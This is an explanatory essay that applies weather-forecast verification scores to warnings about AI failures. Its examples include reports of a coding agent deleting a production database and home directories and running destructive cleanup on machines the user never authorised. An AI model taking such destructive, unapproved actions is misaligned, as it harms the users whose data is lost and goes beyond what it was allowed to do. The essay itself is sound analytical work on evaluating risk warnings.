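# Rewarding informative rather than merely safe warnings about AI failures

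## Safe warnings and informative warnings

A warning about an AI failure is a statement, made in advance, that an AI system may or will go wrong. Developers issue warnings in risk reports, which are published assessments of the risks from their own models. Testers issue them in red-team reports, which describe what they found when they tried to make a system fail. Safety cases also contain warnings. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and an honest one has to list the ways the system could still fail. Forecasters publish probabilities of accidents and misuse. Readers of these warnings have to decide, for example, whether to install a system and how much access to give it.

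Warnings that can hardly turn out wrong are the easiest to write, because the issuer doesn't have to test anything. If readers judge issuers only by whether a warning ever proved false, issuers have a reason to write more of these. Weather forecasters have worked on the same problem since the 1880s, and they learned to score forecasts so that a statement that would be true on any day gets no credit. Much of their method also applies to AI, but it works badly for events that are rare, far in the future, or prevented.

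### Two warnings about one agent

Take an invented AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, running commands and editing files on its user's machines. Two people warn the companies that plan to use it. One of them writes:

> The agent may take harmful actions.

The other writes:

> In the first month of deployment, version 3.2 of the agent will delete or overwrite data that the user did not mention in about 40% of deployments where it has write access to live data and runs outside a sandbox, and in about 1% of other deployments.

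A sandbox is a sealed-off area from which a program cannot reach the rest of the machine. A deployment here means one installation of the agent with one operator.

Suppose operators run the agent outside a sandbox in 100 deployments for a month. The warning "May take harmful actions" could be true whether none of the operators lose data, 40 do, or all 100 do. It would even seem confirmed if the agent left every file alone but insulted a customer by email. Only a proof that the agent cannot do harm would count against the warning, and running the agent cannot provide that proof.

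The longer warning is much easier to show to be wrong. If the true rate were 40 in 100 and the deployments failed independently, a batch of 100 would have fewer than 25 losses only about once in a thousand tries, so a count of 10 would be strong evidence against the warning. The issuer has the trigger wrong if losses are as common inside the sandbox as outside it, and the period wrong if they start only in the third month.

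The two warnings also differ in what an operator can do after reading them. Someone told only that the agent may take harmful actions can only decide whether to use it. The same warning is equally true of the rival product, so it doesn't help the operator choose between them. An operator who reads the longer warning learns which version to avoid, which setting to change, what to back up and how long to monitor the agent closely. The rate helps the operator judge roughly how much effort these precautions are worth.

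A *failure mode* is a specific way an AI system can go wrong, such as deleting data that the user never mentioned. A vague warning about "harmful actions" covers every failure mode at once. It is a *safe warning*, meaning safe for the issuer, because almost no outcome could show it to be wrong. An *informative warning* distinguishes cases where the failure will occur from those where it will not.

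Real documents mix safe and informative warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests on a family of models released on 9 July 2026, says that the models' misbehaviour as coding agents is mostly minor but can "occasionally" be more severe. One of its examples is deleting important data. That wording would be accurate whether the models had deleted data ten times or ten thousand times.

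Elsewhere, the same document is more specific. OpenAI simulated the use of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, inside the company. The model rarely took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, but it did so more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings was part of the cause. It also described a case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines and the model, unable to find machines with those names, ran its destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

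The card's most checkable statement is about a different subject, abusive language. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. From this it estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies in real use would violate its harassment policy. Anyone with access to the logs could later count the violations, and a count of 50 per 100,000 would show that the estimate was much too low. Checking is difficult, though. OpenAI wrote that changes to its simulation had made it infeasible to fairly validate the estimates it had published for GPT-5.5.

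Users soon reported deletions. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his production database on 13 July. He had asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the test suite and then a cleanup command, which emptied a table in the live database because the test settings contained that database's address. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* relays the model developer's explanation of a handful of other losses. With "Full Access Mode" on and no sandbox, the model tried to overwrite a variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and accidentally deleted the directory. The company pointed users to safer permission modes.

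This explanation gives a trigger, an exact behaviour and a remedy, all of which the system card's sentence about deletion lacked. It still gives no rate, and it came after the losses. A press report collected by the AI Incident Database is headlined "The Warning Was in the Manual", which is true in a sense, but the sentence containing "occasionally" would have looked just as sound if nobody had lost a file.

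Specific warnings have a drawback too, because they can leave out other failures. If the company had warned in advance only about wiped home directories, Lemos would have had no warning, because his agent did its damage in a different way.

### Hits, misses and constant warnings

Meteorologists sort yes-or-no forecasts by comparing each with what happened. A *hit* is an event that the forecaster warned of, a *miss* is an event without a warning, and a *false alarm* is a warning without an event. *Forecast verification*, a guide kept by a World Meteorological Organization working group, adds the *correct negative*, where there was neither a warning nor an event. It gives the example of a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives.

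Rain fell on 105 of those 365 days, or 29%. This is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the event happens. Before looking at the forecast, a reader would put the chance of rain on any given day at 29%. A reader who looks at the forecast can make a better estimate, because rain fell on 82 of the 120 days when the forecast was "rain" (68%) and on 23 of the 245 days when it was "no rain" (9%).

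A forecaster who predicts rain every day would have 105 hits, 260 false alarms and no misses over the same year. One who never predicts rain would have 105 misses and no false alarms. In both cases the reader's estimate stays at 29% every morning. Both forecasters issue a *constant warning*, the same warning or probability for every case (constant silence counts as one), so the reader learns nothing from either. The two policies still have different consequences for people who follow them. Someone who follows the first carries an umbrella on 260 dry days, while someone who follows the second gets wet 105 times. The forecasters also attract different kinds of blame.

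A constant forecast may be perfectly precise but still not useful. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) gives the example of someone who forecasts the yearly average high temperature every day. This forecaster is unbiased, since the errors cancel over the year, but is not very accurate and doesn't help anyone decide what to wear in January. The forecasts lack *resolution*, which *Forecast verification* describes as the ability to sort events into groups with different frequencies. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) treats resolution as the measure of a forecast's information content. A forecast can have resolution and still be wrong. If a tester's warnings reliably fell on the agents that turned out harmless, readers who noticed the pattern could reverse the warnings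 and make good predictions.

Nobody can tell from a warning's wording alone whether it is constant. "The agent may take harmful actions" carries no information if the issuer attaches it to every agent. If a tester with a good record wrote it about only one agent in twenty, operators would be right to take notice, even though it is vague. Whether a warning is informative also depends on which cases the reader needs to tell apart. A figure of 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies is exact and checkable, but it applies to all replies alike, so it doesn't help a reader predict which conversations will go wrong. It does help a reader who is choosing between models and can compare it with the figures for the others.

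### Three senses of a good forecast

Forecasters and the people who use forecasts often mean different things when they call a forecast good. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) separated three meanings. *Consistency* is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. *Quality* is agreement between the forecast and what happened. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecast in their decisions. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) applies the same division to epidemics, and *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) applies it to power markets.

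How consistent a safe warning is depends on what its issuer believes. A tester who has barely looked at an agent, and thinks only that it might do harm, reports that judgement faithfully by writing "may". A tester who expects losses in 40% of unsandboxed deployments and writes the same word has said nothing false, but has withheld most of what he believes. Outsiders can seldom tell these two testers apart because, as *Forecasting Electricity Prices* points out, the judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind. Brooks and Doswell, who checked 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City, declined to assess consistency for this reason, though they noted that it is the only one of the three that the forecaster fully controls. AI developers may be easier to check than lone forecasters because they keep internal test results, which an auditor with access could compare with the published wording.

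*Forecast verification* lists nine separate attributes of forecast quality, and a forecast can do well on one and badly on another. A safe warning seems to do well because no outcome ever contradicts it, but most of the attributes can't be measured for a warning that says only that something "may" happen, since it gives no probability to compare with an observed frequency. The warning can be scored if it is read as "yes" for every case, but it is then equivalent to predicting rain every day.

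Safe warnings do worst on value. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing what users decide. *Forecast verification* gives the standard example of quality without value, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A safe warning about an AI agent is also right and changes nothing, but unlike the Sahara forecast, it has no chance of being wrong.

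A warning's usefulness also depends on what the reader already knows. An operator who didn't know that a coding agent could delete data might start making backups after reading even a vague warning in a system card. Most operators of coding agents in 2026 have heard of this danger, so they would learn nothing from the same warning.

A low-quality forecast can also be valuable. The guide describes a weather model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region. Storms do form there, but not exactly where the model predicted. The forecast is poor by most standard measures, yet it could be very valuable to a forecaster preparing a public warning. Similarly, an advance warning about wiped home directories would have been wrong about the details of Lemos's case, but it might still have led him to check what else the agent could reach.

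### A case of 1,000 deployments

To illustrate these distinctions with invented numbers, suppose operators install the same agent at 1,000 sites. During the first month, the agent takes a destructive action, such as deleting live data, at 50 of them, a base rate of 5%. Before the month begins, three reporters publish their views.

Reporter A warns about all 1,000 deployments. Reporter B gives each one a 5% probability of a destructive action, based on earlier versions of the agent. Reporter C warns only about the 100 deployments in which the agent has write access to live data and no sandbox. Destructive actions occur in 40 of those 100 deployments and in 10 of the other 900.

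| Reporter | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warns about all 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 5% for each | – | – | – | – |
| C: warns about 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 890 |

B's row is empty because whether a probability of 5% counts as a warning depends on the level of risk at which a reader would act. An operator who acts at 1% would treat B's figure as a warning about every deployment, and one who acts at 10% would not treat it as a warning about any of them.

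All three reporters could be sincere. A missed no failures, and B's probability equals the overall frequency. C raised 60 false alarms and left 10 operators without a warning.

The case is simpler than reality in two ways. Operators discover every destructive action within the month, whereas a real operator may not notice a missing file until much later. The case also assumes that no operator acts on what the reporters publish. If C's 100 operators had switched their sandboxes on, many of the 40 failures would not have happened, and C's warnings would have looked like false alarms.

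## How forecasters score a warning that is always true

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. For each district he wrote that conditions were either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, and he later checked these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts the results from March to May into one table:

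| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that his accuracy in some districts was 100% for the whole period. He would have scored 100% in any district where he never forecast a tornado and none occurred.

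The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied within two months. He pointed out that tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time without studying the weather. Finley was right about 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and wrong about the other 72, so he gave 44 fewer correct answers than that forecaster would have.

Finley's readers still learned more than they would have from a constant forecast. A tornado came after 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, against a base rate of 1.8%. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen thought this kind of comparison was the right way to judge any forecaster, and he tried it on two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg from the summer of 1883. Warm weather followed 17% of the "warm" forecasts made a month ahead and 14% of the "cold" ones. For daily forecasts,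 the figures were 77% and 0%. Although the month-ahead forecasts varied, readers learned almost as little from them as from a constant forecast.

Despite this, General William Hazen ended the tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed that predicting a tornado would do more harm than the tornado itself, according to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*.

### Taking luck out of the count

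Gilbert proposed dividing Finley's hits by the number of times he forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. That gives 28 ÷ 123, or 0.228. Meteorologists reinvented this ratio in 1949 and again in the 1970s, and now call it the *threat score* or *critical success index*. It leaves out the 2,680 easy cases, so a forecaster who never warns scores zero. Gilbert wasn't satisfied with the ratio because it also rises and falls with how common the event is.

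He therefore estimated how many hits to expect by chance. If Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, he would have expected 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from both 28 and 123 gives 26.2 ÷ 121.2, or 0.216. This corrected ratio is the *Gilbert skill score*.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce took another route in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a two-page note in the journal *Science*. He imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible source on some occasions and guesses at random on the others, and worked out how often this person would need the infallible source to match Finley's record. Let *i* be the share of occasions with the infallible source, and *q* the share of guesses that come out as "tornado". Then:

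- share of tornadoes forecast = *i* + (1 − *i*)*q*
- share of tornado-free occasions with a "tornado" forecast = (1 − *i*)*q*

The difference between the two shares is *i*. Finley forecast 54.9% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the tornado-free occasions, so *i* is 0.523. He did as well as someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and said "tornado" at random on about one in 18 of the remaining occasions. A forecaster who always gives the same answer has an *i* of zero, whichever answer it is.

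### Yes-or-no scores for the 1,000 deployments

The same arithmetic applies to reporters A and C in the 1,000 invented deployments, 50 of which had a destructive action. The table below adds a reporter who never warns and uses the modern names in *Forecast verification*.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A: always warns | Never warns | C: warns about 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | (hits + correct negatives) ÷ all cases | 5% | 95% | 93% |
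| Hit rate | hits ÷ all events | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ all warnings | 95% | undefined | 60% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all non-events | 100% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Critical success index | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Gilbert skill score | the same, with lucky hits taken out | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Peirce score | hit rate − false alarm rate | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

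Percent correct is misleading here, as it was for Finley, because C scores two points below a reporter who never warns. Hit rate has the opposite fault, because A scores 100% by warning everybody. A company that boasted that its risk reports had mentioned every failure that later occurred would be quoting a hit rate, which would mean little without a count of the predicted failures that never happened.

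The two false-alarm measures have confusingly similar names. C's false alarm *ratio* of 60% means that no damage followed three in five of C's warnings, which matters to an operator who has just received one. C's false alarm *rate* of 6.3% means that C sent warnings to about one in 16 of the operators whose agents did no damage.

A's critical success index always equals the base rate. It is only 0.05 here because damage was rare, and the same warning would have scored 0.90 if the agent had done damage at 900 of the 1,000 sites. This matters for AI because some failures are very common. If a determined attempt can get round the safeguards of nearly every language model, a tester who predicts this for every model will have an excellent critical success index. The Gilbert and Peirce scores are zero for both constant policies at any base rate, as long as both events and non-events occur.

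Peirce's score also sets a trade-off between hits and false alarms. In the 1,000 deployments, each extra hit adds 1/50 to the score and each extra false alarm subtracts 1/950, so one hit makes up for 19 false alarms. C could therefore improve its score by also warning about any group of deployments with a risk above the 5% base rate, even if 93 of every 100 of those warnings would be false. The ratio depends only on how rare the event is, not on how bad a lost database or an unnecessary precaution would be for the operator. For very rare events, a false alarm counts so little relative to a hit that the score is close to a plain hit rate.

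All of these scores also depend on someone deciding beforehand what counts as a warning and what counts as an event. H. H. Clayton, another American in the debate, complained in 1891 that marking forecasts simply as right or wrong ignored how vague they were. He had observed two years earlier that a more specific forecast is generally worth more but succeeds less often. Judges usually allowed some latitude for this reason, and Clayton wanted them to state how much in advance so that personal bias couldn't affect the marking. Someone would have to define a warning such as "may take harmful actions" much more precisely before entering it in a two-by-two table.

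### Scoring a probability

The table again leaves out reporter B, who gave every deployment a probability of 5%. Murphy, whom Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, wrote that when forecasters hide their uncertainty, the result is generally "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

Weather forecasters seem to have begun stating uncertainty in numbers only in 1906, so the people who argued over Finley's forecasts had no need to score such statements. The usual method for scoring them comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* by Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier opens by remarking that checking forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on how to measure a forecast's quality.

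The *Brier score*, in the form now common for yes-or-no events, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. B's squared error is 0.95², or 0.9025, for each of the 50 deployments with a destructive action and 0.05², or 0.0025, for each of the other 950, so B's Brier score is 0.0475.

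That Brier score looks close to perfect only because destructive actions are rare. A reporter who always put the chance of one at 0% would score 0.05. Brier scores therefore mean little until a reader compares them with the score of someone who knew only the base rate.

The Brier score has a property that many plausible alternatives lack. Suppose a tester believes that the chance of data loss in a certain deployment is 40%. If she states a probability *p*, her expected penalty is

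0.4(1 − *p*)² + 0.6*p*² = (*p* − 0.4)² + 0.24.

Her expected penalty can't go below 0.24, and it reaches that minimum only if she states 40%. Stating 90% would raise it to 0.49, and falling back on the base rate of 5% would raise it to about 0.36.

If her employer instead scores her on the unsquared distance between *p* and the outcome, her expected penalty becomes 0.4(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*, or 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is lowest when *p* is zero. Her expected penalty is 0.48 if she honestly reports 40%, but only 0.40 if she falsely reports 0%. Under this rule, a tester who wants a good record should report every risk below 50% as 0%.

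A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The squared penalty is proper, unlike the unsquared one. Murphy found no sign that anyone in the Finley debate had considered how a score might change what forecasters write, though he noted that Brier discussed this in 1950.

A tester who knows more than B should expect a worse score under a proper rule if she copies B's number than if she reports her own estimate. The rule does not force anyone to be informative, though. If B can't tell one deployment from another, 5% is the honest answer, and B can't expect to do better than 0.0475 by stating anything else.

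### What the Brier score is made of

Suppose C also publishes probabilities, giving 40% to each of the 100 named deployments and 1.1% (one in 90) to each of the other 900, and these figures match what later happens. Another reporter, D, names the same 100 deployments but gives each of them 90% and the rest 0%. C scores 0.0339, which is better than B's 0.0475. D scores 0.0590, which is worse than B's score even though D named the same deployments as C.

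The reason becomes clear when the score is split into three parts. Take all the cases that received the same forecast *p*, and let *f* be the share of them in which the event happened. A share *f* of these cases each costs (1 − *p*)², and the remaining share, 1 − *f*, costs *p*² each. The average cost within the group is then

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

The algebra is the same as for the tester, with an observed frequency in place of her belief. The term (*p* − *f*)² penalizes the forecaster for stating a probability that differs from the frequency. The term *f*(1 − *f*) remains even if the two agree, and it is small when nearly all the cases in the group turned out the same way.

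Let *b* be the base rate. Averaging *f*(1 − *f*) over all the groups, with each group counted according to its size, gives *b*(1 − *b*) minus the average of (*f* − *b*)². So the whole score is

Brier score = average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first average measures calibration error, the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The second average, resolution, is subtracted, so it lowers the penalty. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster.

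| Reporter | Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5% for all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| C | 40% for 100, 1.1% for 900 | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0339 |
| D | 90% for 100, 0% for 900 | 0.0251 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0590 |

B is perfectly calibrated, as is anyone who always states the correct base rate. But B's forecasts are all the same, so there are no groups to compare and the resolution is zero. D has as much resolution as C but loses nearly twice that amount by exaggerating.

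C's figures match the outcome exactly, which is unrealistic, but C would still beat B with less accurate ones. If C had said 30% and 2%, the score would have been 0.0350, still far better than B's. If C had kept the forecast for the other 900 at 1.1%, the forecast for the named deployments could have been as high as about 76% before C did worse than B. A tester who has found a real difference between two groups can therefore be quite wrong about its size and still score better than B.

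Murphy published this decomposition in 1973 with a long derivation. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same three numbers by scoring three sets of forecasts. The first is the set the forecaster issued. The second is a recalibrated set, which replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency for its group. The third is a reference set, which contains what people would have used without the forecaster, such as the base rate.

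For D, the issued forecasts score 0.0590, the recalibrated ones 0.0339 and the reference 0.0475. Recalibration would lower D's score by 0.0251, which is its calibration error. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.0136 better than the reference, which is D's resolution. Siegert's version works for any score, and it can be understood without the algebra as a comparison between D and a reader who has learned to correct for D's exaggerations.

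The recalibration step needs many cases for each stated probability. Suppose a risk report gives 30 different probabilities, each for one event. Each group then contains only one event, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and the recalibrated forecasts look perfect even if the original probabilities were chosen at random. Siegert warns of problems when the number of distinct forecasts approaches the number of cases, and suggests smoother ways of recalibrating, such as fitting a curve. Analysts often group similar probabilities into bins instead, but then the three parts may not add up to the original score.

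### Sharpness subject to calibration

Sharpness is how far forecasts depart from the base rate, whether or not they are right. The average of (*p* − *b*)² measures it in the same units as resolution. B's sharpness is zero, C's is 0.0136 and D's is 0.0745. D is the sharpest of the three but has the worst score, so sharpness alone doesn't make forecasts good.

Calibration can't be one either. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) showed this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. An "ideal" forecaster saw the first number and forecast the second curve. A "climatological" forecaster, the counterpart of B, ignored the number and always forecast the wide curve that outcomes follow in the long run.

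The ideal and climatological forecasters both passed the standard calibration check. The ideal forecaster's 90% ranges contained the outcome 90.0% of the time, and the climatological forecaster's 90.7% of the time. But the ideal forecaster's ranges were 3.29 units wide on average, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. Two more forecasters, whose forecasts contained deliberate errors, also passed. Proper scoring rules ranked the ideal forecaster first, the two with deliberate errors next, and the climatological forecaster last.

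Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. This means moving forecasts as far from the base rate as possible while the stated probabilities still match the observed frequencies. C follows this rule better than B, but its forecasts may not be as sharp as they could be. Suppose 50 of the 100 named deployments also let the agent run cleanup commands without asking, and 35 of those 50 lost data, compared with 5 of the other 50. Forecasts of 70% for the first 50, 10% for the other 50 and 1.1% for the unnamed deployments would be as well calibrated as C's and would lower the Brier score from 0.0339 to 0.0249.

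In the same paper, Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts. The simplest method took the latest wind speed and added a spread based on recent errors. It looked better on the standard calibration plot than a conventional statistical model, which was visibly miscalibrated, but the statistical model had the better overall score. The third method, which also used readings from nearby weather stations, scored best. It looked well calibrated on the same plot, and its forecast ranges were about 20% narrower than the statistical model's.

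A developer could therefore publish well-calibrated probabilities about its models for years and tell its readers very little. Gneiting and colleagues' main recommendation is to assess sharpness routinely, because earlier comparisons of forecasting methods had concentrated on calibration.

### Counting the gain in bits

Another proper rule, the *logarithmic score*, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, and with the base rate's score subtracted, the result is a number of *bits* gained or lost. A forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the base rate gave it, and loses one by giving it half. B gains nothing on any deployment, because B's probability is the base rate. C's account is more varied:

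| Outcome | Deployments | C's probability for it | Base rate's probability | Bits per deployment | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, data lost | 40 | 40% | 5% | +3.00 | +120 |
| Named, nothing lost | 60 | 60% | 95% | −0.66 | −40 |
| Not named, data lost | 10 | 1.1% | 5% | −2.17 | −22 |
| Not named, nothing lost | 890 | 98.9% | 95% | +0.06 | +52 |

C ends 110 bits ahead. A reporter who foresaw every outcome with certainty would have gained 286 bits, so C supplied 38% of the available information. Nearly half of C's net gain comes from correctly telling 890 operators that their risk was below the base rate, which a reporter who warned everyone could not have told them.

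D gave data loss a probability of zero in 900 deployments, and it happened in ten of them. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so D's total logarithmic score is infinitely bad, and no later success can improve it. If D had said 0.1% instead of 0%, D would have finished about 20 bits behind the base rate. Under the Brier score, each of the ten errors adds a penalty of 1, and D can recover.

Whether this severity is desirable depends on the use. It is appropriate when a developer declares a failure impossible, because a reader who believes that has no reason to take precautions. But a single mistaken entry or unforeseen event can decide the whole comparison. Gneiting and colleagues credit the logarithmic score with many good properties but say it lacks robustness.

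### Choosing what to compare with

These calculations give credit relative to a *reference forecast*, which so far has been the base rate. The *Brier skill score* makes this comparison explicit. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's, which comes to 0 for B, 0.29 for C and −0.24 for D. A constant 5% forecast scores exactly 0 on this measure. *Forecast verification* cautions that the skill score is not strictly proper and is unstable in small samples, especially when events are rare.

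The base rate is often too easy to beat. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement over the best naive prediction, which they show depends on how serious the mistakes are as well as on the base rate. Siegert would compare a forecast with whatever people would have used without it. He tested this on 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had been rising. Against the long-run average, the forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees, on a score that extends Brier's method to quantities such as temperature. Against a simple rule based on the previous summer, the resolution was 0.043 degrees, so the simple rule accounted for almost half of the apparent skill.

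For an AI agent, last year's figures might be the previous version's record. Suppose that version destroyed data in 1% of deployments, and B was the first to work out that the new one would do so in 5%. Against a reference of 1%, B's identical forecasts gain about 60 bits over the 1,000 deployments, more than half of what C gained over the 5% reference. B still can't distinguish one operator from another, but has told them all that the new version is worse. Clayton raised this point in 1889, when he objected that Gilbert took his base rate from the period he was scoring. Murphy agreed that this gives forecasters no credit for recognising that the period would be unusual.

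A badly chosen reference can also make forecasts with no skill look skillful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands whose forecasts are random draws from each island's usual range of temperatures, unrelated to the actual day. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. If the islands have the same climate, the forecasts score zero, as they should. They then made one island warmer and the other colder, and scored both together. As the difference in climate grew, three widely used measures, including the Brier skill score and the Gilbert skill score, rose steadily until the random forecasts looked nearly perfect.

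The scores rose because the combined base rate matched neither island's own rate. A forecaster could beat it just by knowing which island was warm, as every islander does.

Hamill and Juras found the same effect in real rain forecasts for the mainland United States, covering January and February over 25 years. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in a day. With all locations in a single table, the Gilbert skill score was about 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six classes by how often such rain falls and scored each class separately, the average was about 0.28.

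Mixing old and new models could inflate a tester's record in the same way. Suppose that 400 of 500 older models have a certain fault and 50 of 500 newer ones do. A tester who knows only these rates warns about 80% of the older models and 10% of the newer ones, chosen at random. Over all 1,000 models, she can expect a Peirce score of about 0.49, close to Finley's 0.52, though she knows nothing about any particular model except its age.

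C's record looks suspicious by this standard too. C always warns about the 100 named deployments and never warns about the other 900. Within each group, that is a constant forecast with a Peirce score of zero, so all of the 0.74 comes from the difference between the groups. Whether C deserves credit for it depends on who already knew about that difference. If operators already knew that an agent with live data and no sandbox is far more dangerous, C is like someone who announces which island is warm. But if C's tests revealed the difference, C should get the credit, and scoring the groups separately would wrongly take it away.

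Hamill and Juras recommend scoring cases with similar base rates together and then averaging the scores, or redefining the event so that it is equally common in every group. Both are difficult with small samples, because each group may contain only a few events. They also suggest an easy check before scoring anyone, which is to run a forecast containing only common knowledge through the same calculation and confirm that it scores zero.

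## Tying a warning to a decision

Two operators can be right to respond differently to the same warning about the same agent if one could rebuild any lost data in an hour and the other would lose a year of customer orders. A Brier score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. Since the early twentieth century, meteorologists have modeled such readers using only the cost of a precaution and the size of the loss it prevents.

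### When a precaution pays

Suppose that protecting one deployment of the agent for a month costs C, which includes extra backups and the inconvenience of a sandbox, for instance. (Here C is a sum of money, not reporter C.) A destructive action in an unprotected deployment costs L. Assume that protection works fully, so an operator who protects a deployment pays only C.

Suppose a destructive action has probability *p* and would cause a loss of L, and protection against it costs C. An operator without protection can expect to lose *p*L, so protection is cheaper when *p* exceeds C/L, the *cost-loss ratio*. An operator who can avoid a $10,000 loss by spending $500 has a ratio of 5% and should protect every deployment with a risk above 5%. If the $500 prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 10%.

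An operator who knows only the base rate can sensibly protect either every deployment or none. Across the 1,000 deployments, protecting all of them costs 1,000C and protecting none costs 50L. An operator who follows reporter C's yes-or-no warnings pays 100C to protect the named deployments and loses 10L in the others. An operator with perfect knowledge would pay only 50C. The table gives each expense in units of L.

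| C/L | Protect all | Protect none | Follow reporter C | Perfect knowledge | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 10.5 | 0.25 | −1.16 |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | 12 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 60 | 25 | −0.40 |

A forecast's *relative value* is its saving over the cheaper of the two constant policies, divided by the saving that perfect knowledge would bring. At a ratio of 5%, reporter C's warnings cut the expense from 50L to 15L, a saving of 35L. Perfect knowledge would cut it to 2.5L, a saving of 47.5L. The relative value is therefore 35 ÷ 47.5, or about 0.74.

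Reporter C's Peirce score was also 0.74. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains that relative value is highest for users whose ratio equals the base rate, and that this maximum always equals the Peirce score. The Peirce score therefore measures the value of a set of warnings to the reader who gains most from them.

Reporter C's warnings save money only for operators with a ratio between about 1.1% and 40%, the frequencies of damage among unnamed and named deployments. Above 40%, protection costs too much even for a named deployment, and below 1.1% it is worth buying even for an unnamed one. Operators outside this range would do worse by following the warnings than by ignoring them. Palmer and Richardson advise such operators to return to the better constant policy.

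They wouldn't have to work this out for themselves if reporter C published the probabilities of 40% and 1.1%. An operator with a ratio of 0.5% would protect everything, because both figures exceed it, and one with a ratio of 50% would protect nothing, because neither does. Neither operator would gain from the report, but it wouldn't mislead them.

Reporter D, who gave the same 100 deployments a 90% chance of failure and the rest 0%, would mislead both operators. The operator with a 0.5% threshold would leave 900 deployments unprotected and lose 10.5L instead of 5L. The operator with a 50% threshold would protect 100 deployments and lose 60L instead of 50L. But an operator with a threshold between 1.1% and 40% would do as well with D's figures as with reporter C's. Exaggeration hurts operators whose threshold lies between the stated probability and the true one.

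Extra detail is also useful only to readers whose decision it changes. Suppose the warning divides the 100 named deployments into 50 with a 70% risk and 50 with a 10% risk. An operator who protects any deployment with a risk above 5% still protects all 100 and saves nothing more. An operator whose threshold is 20% protects only the riskier 50, and her expense falls from 30L to 25L.

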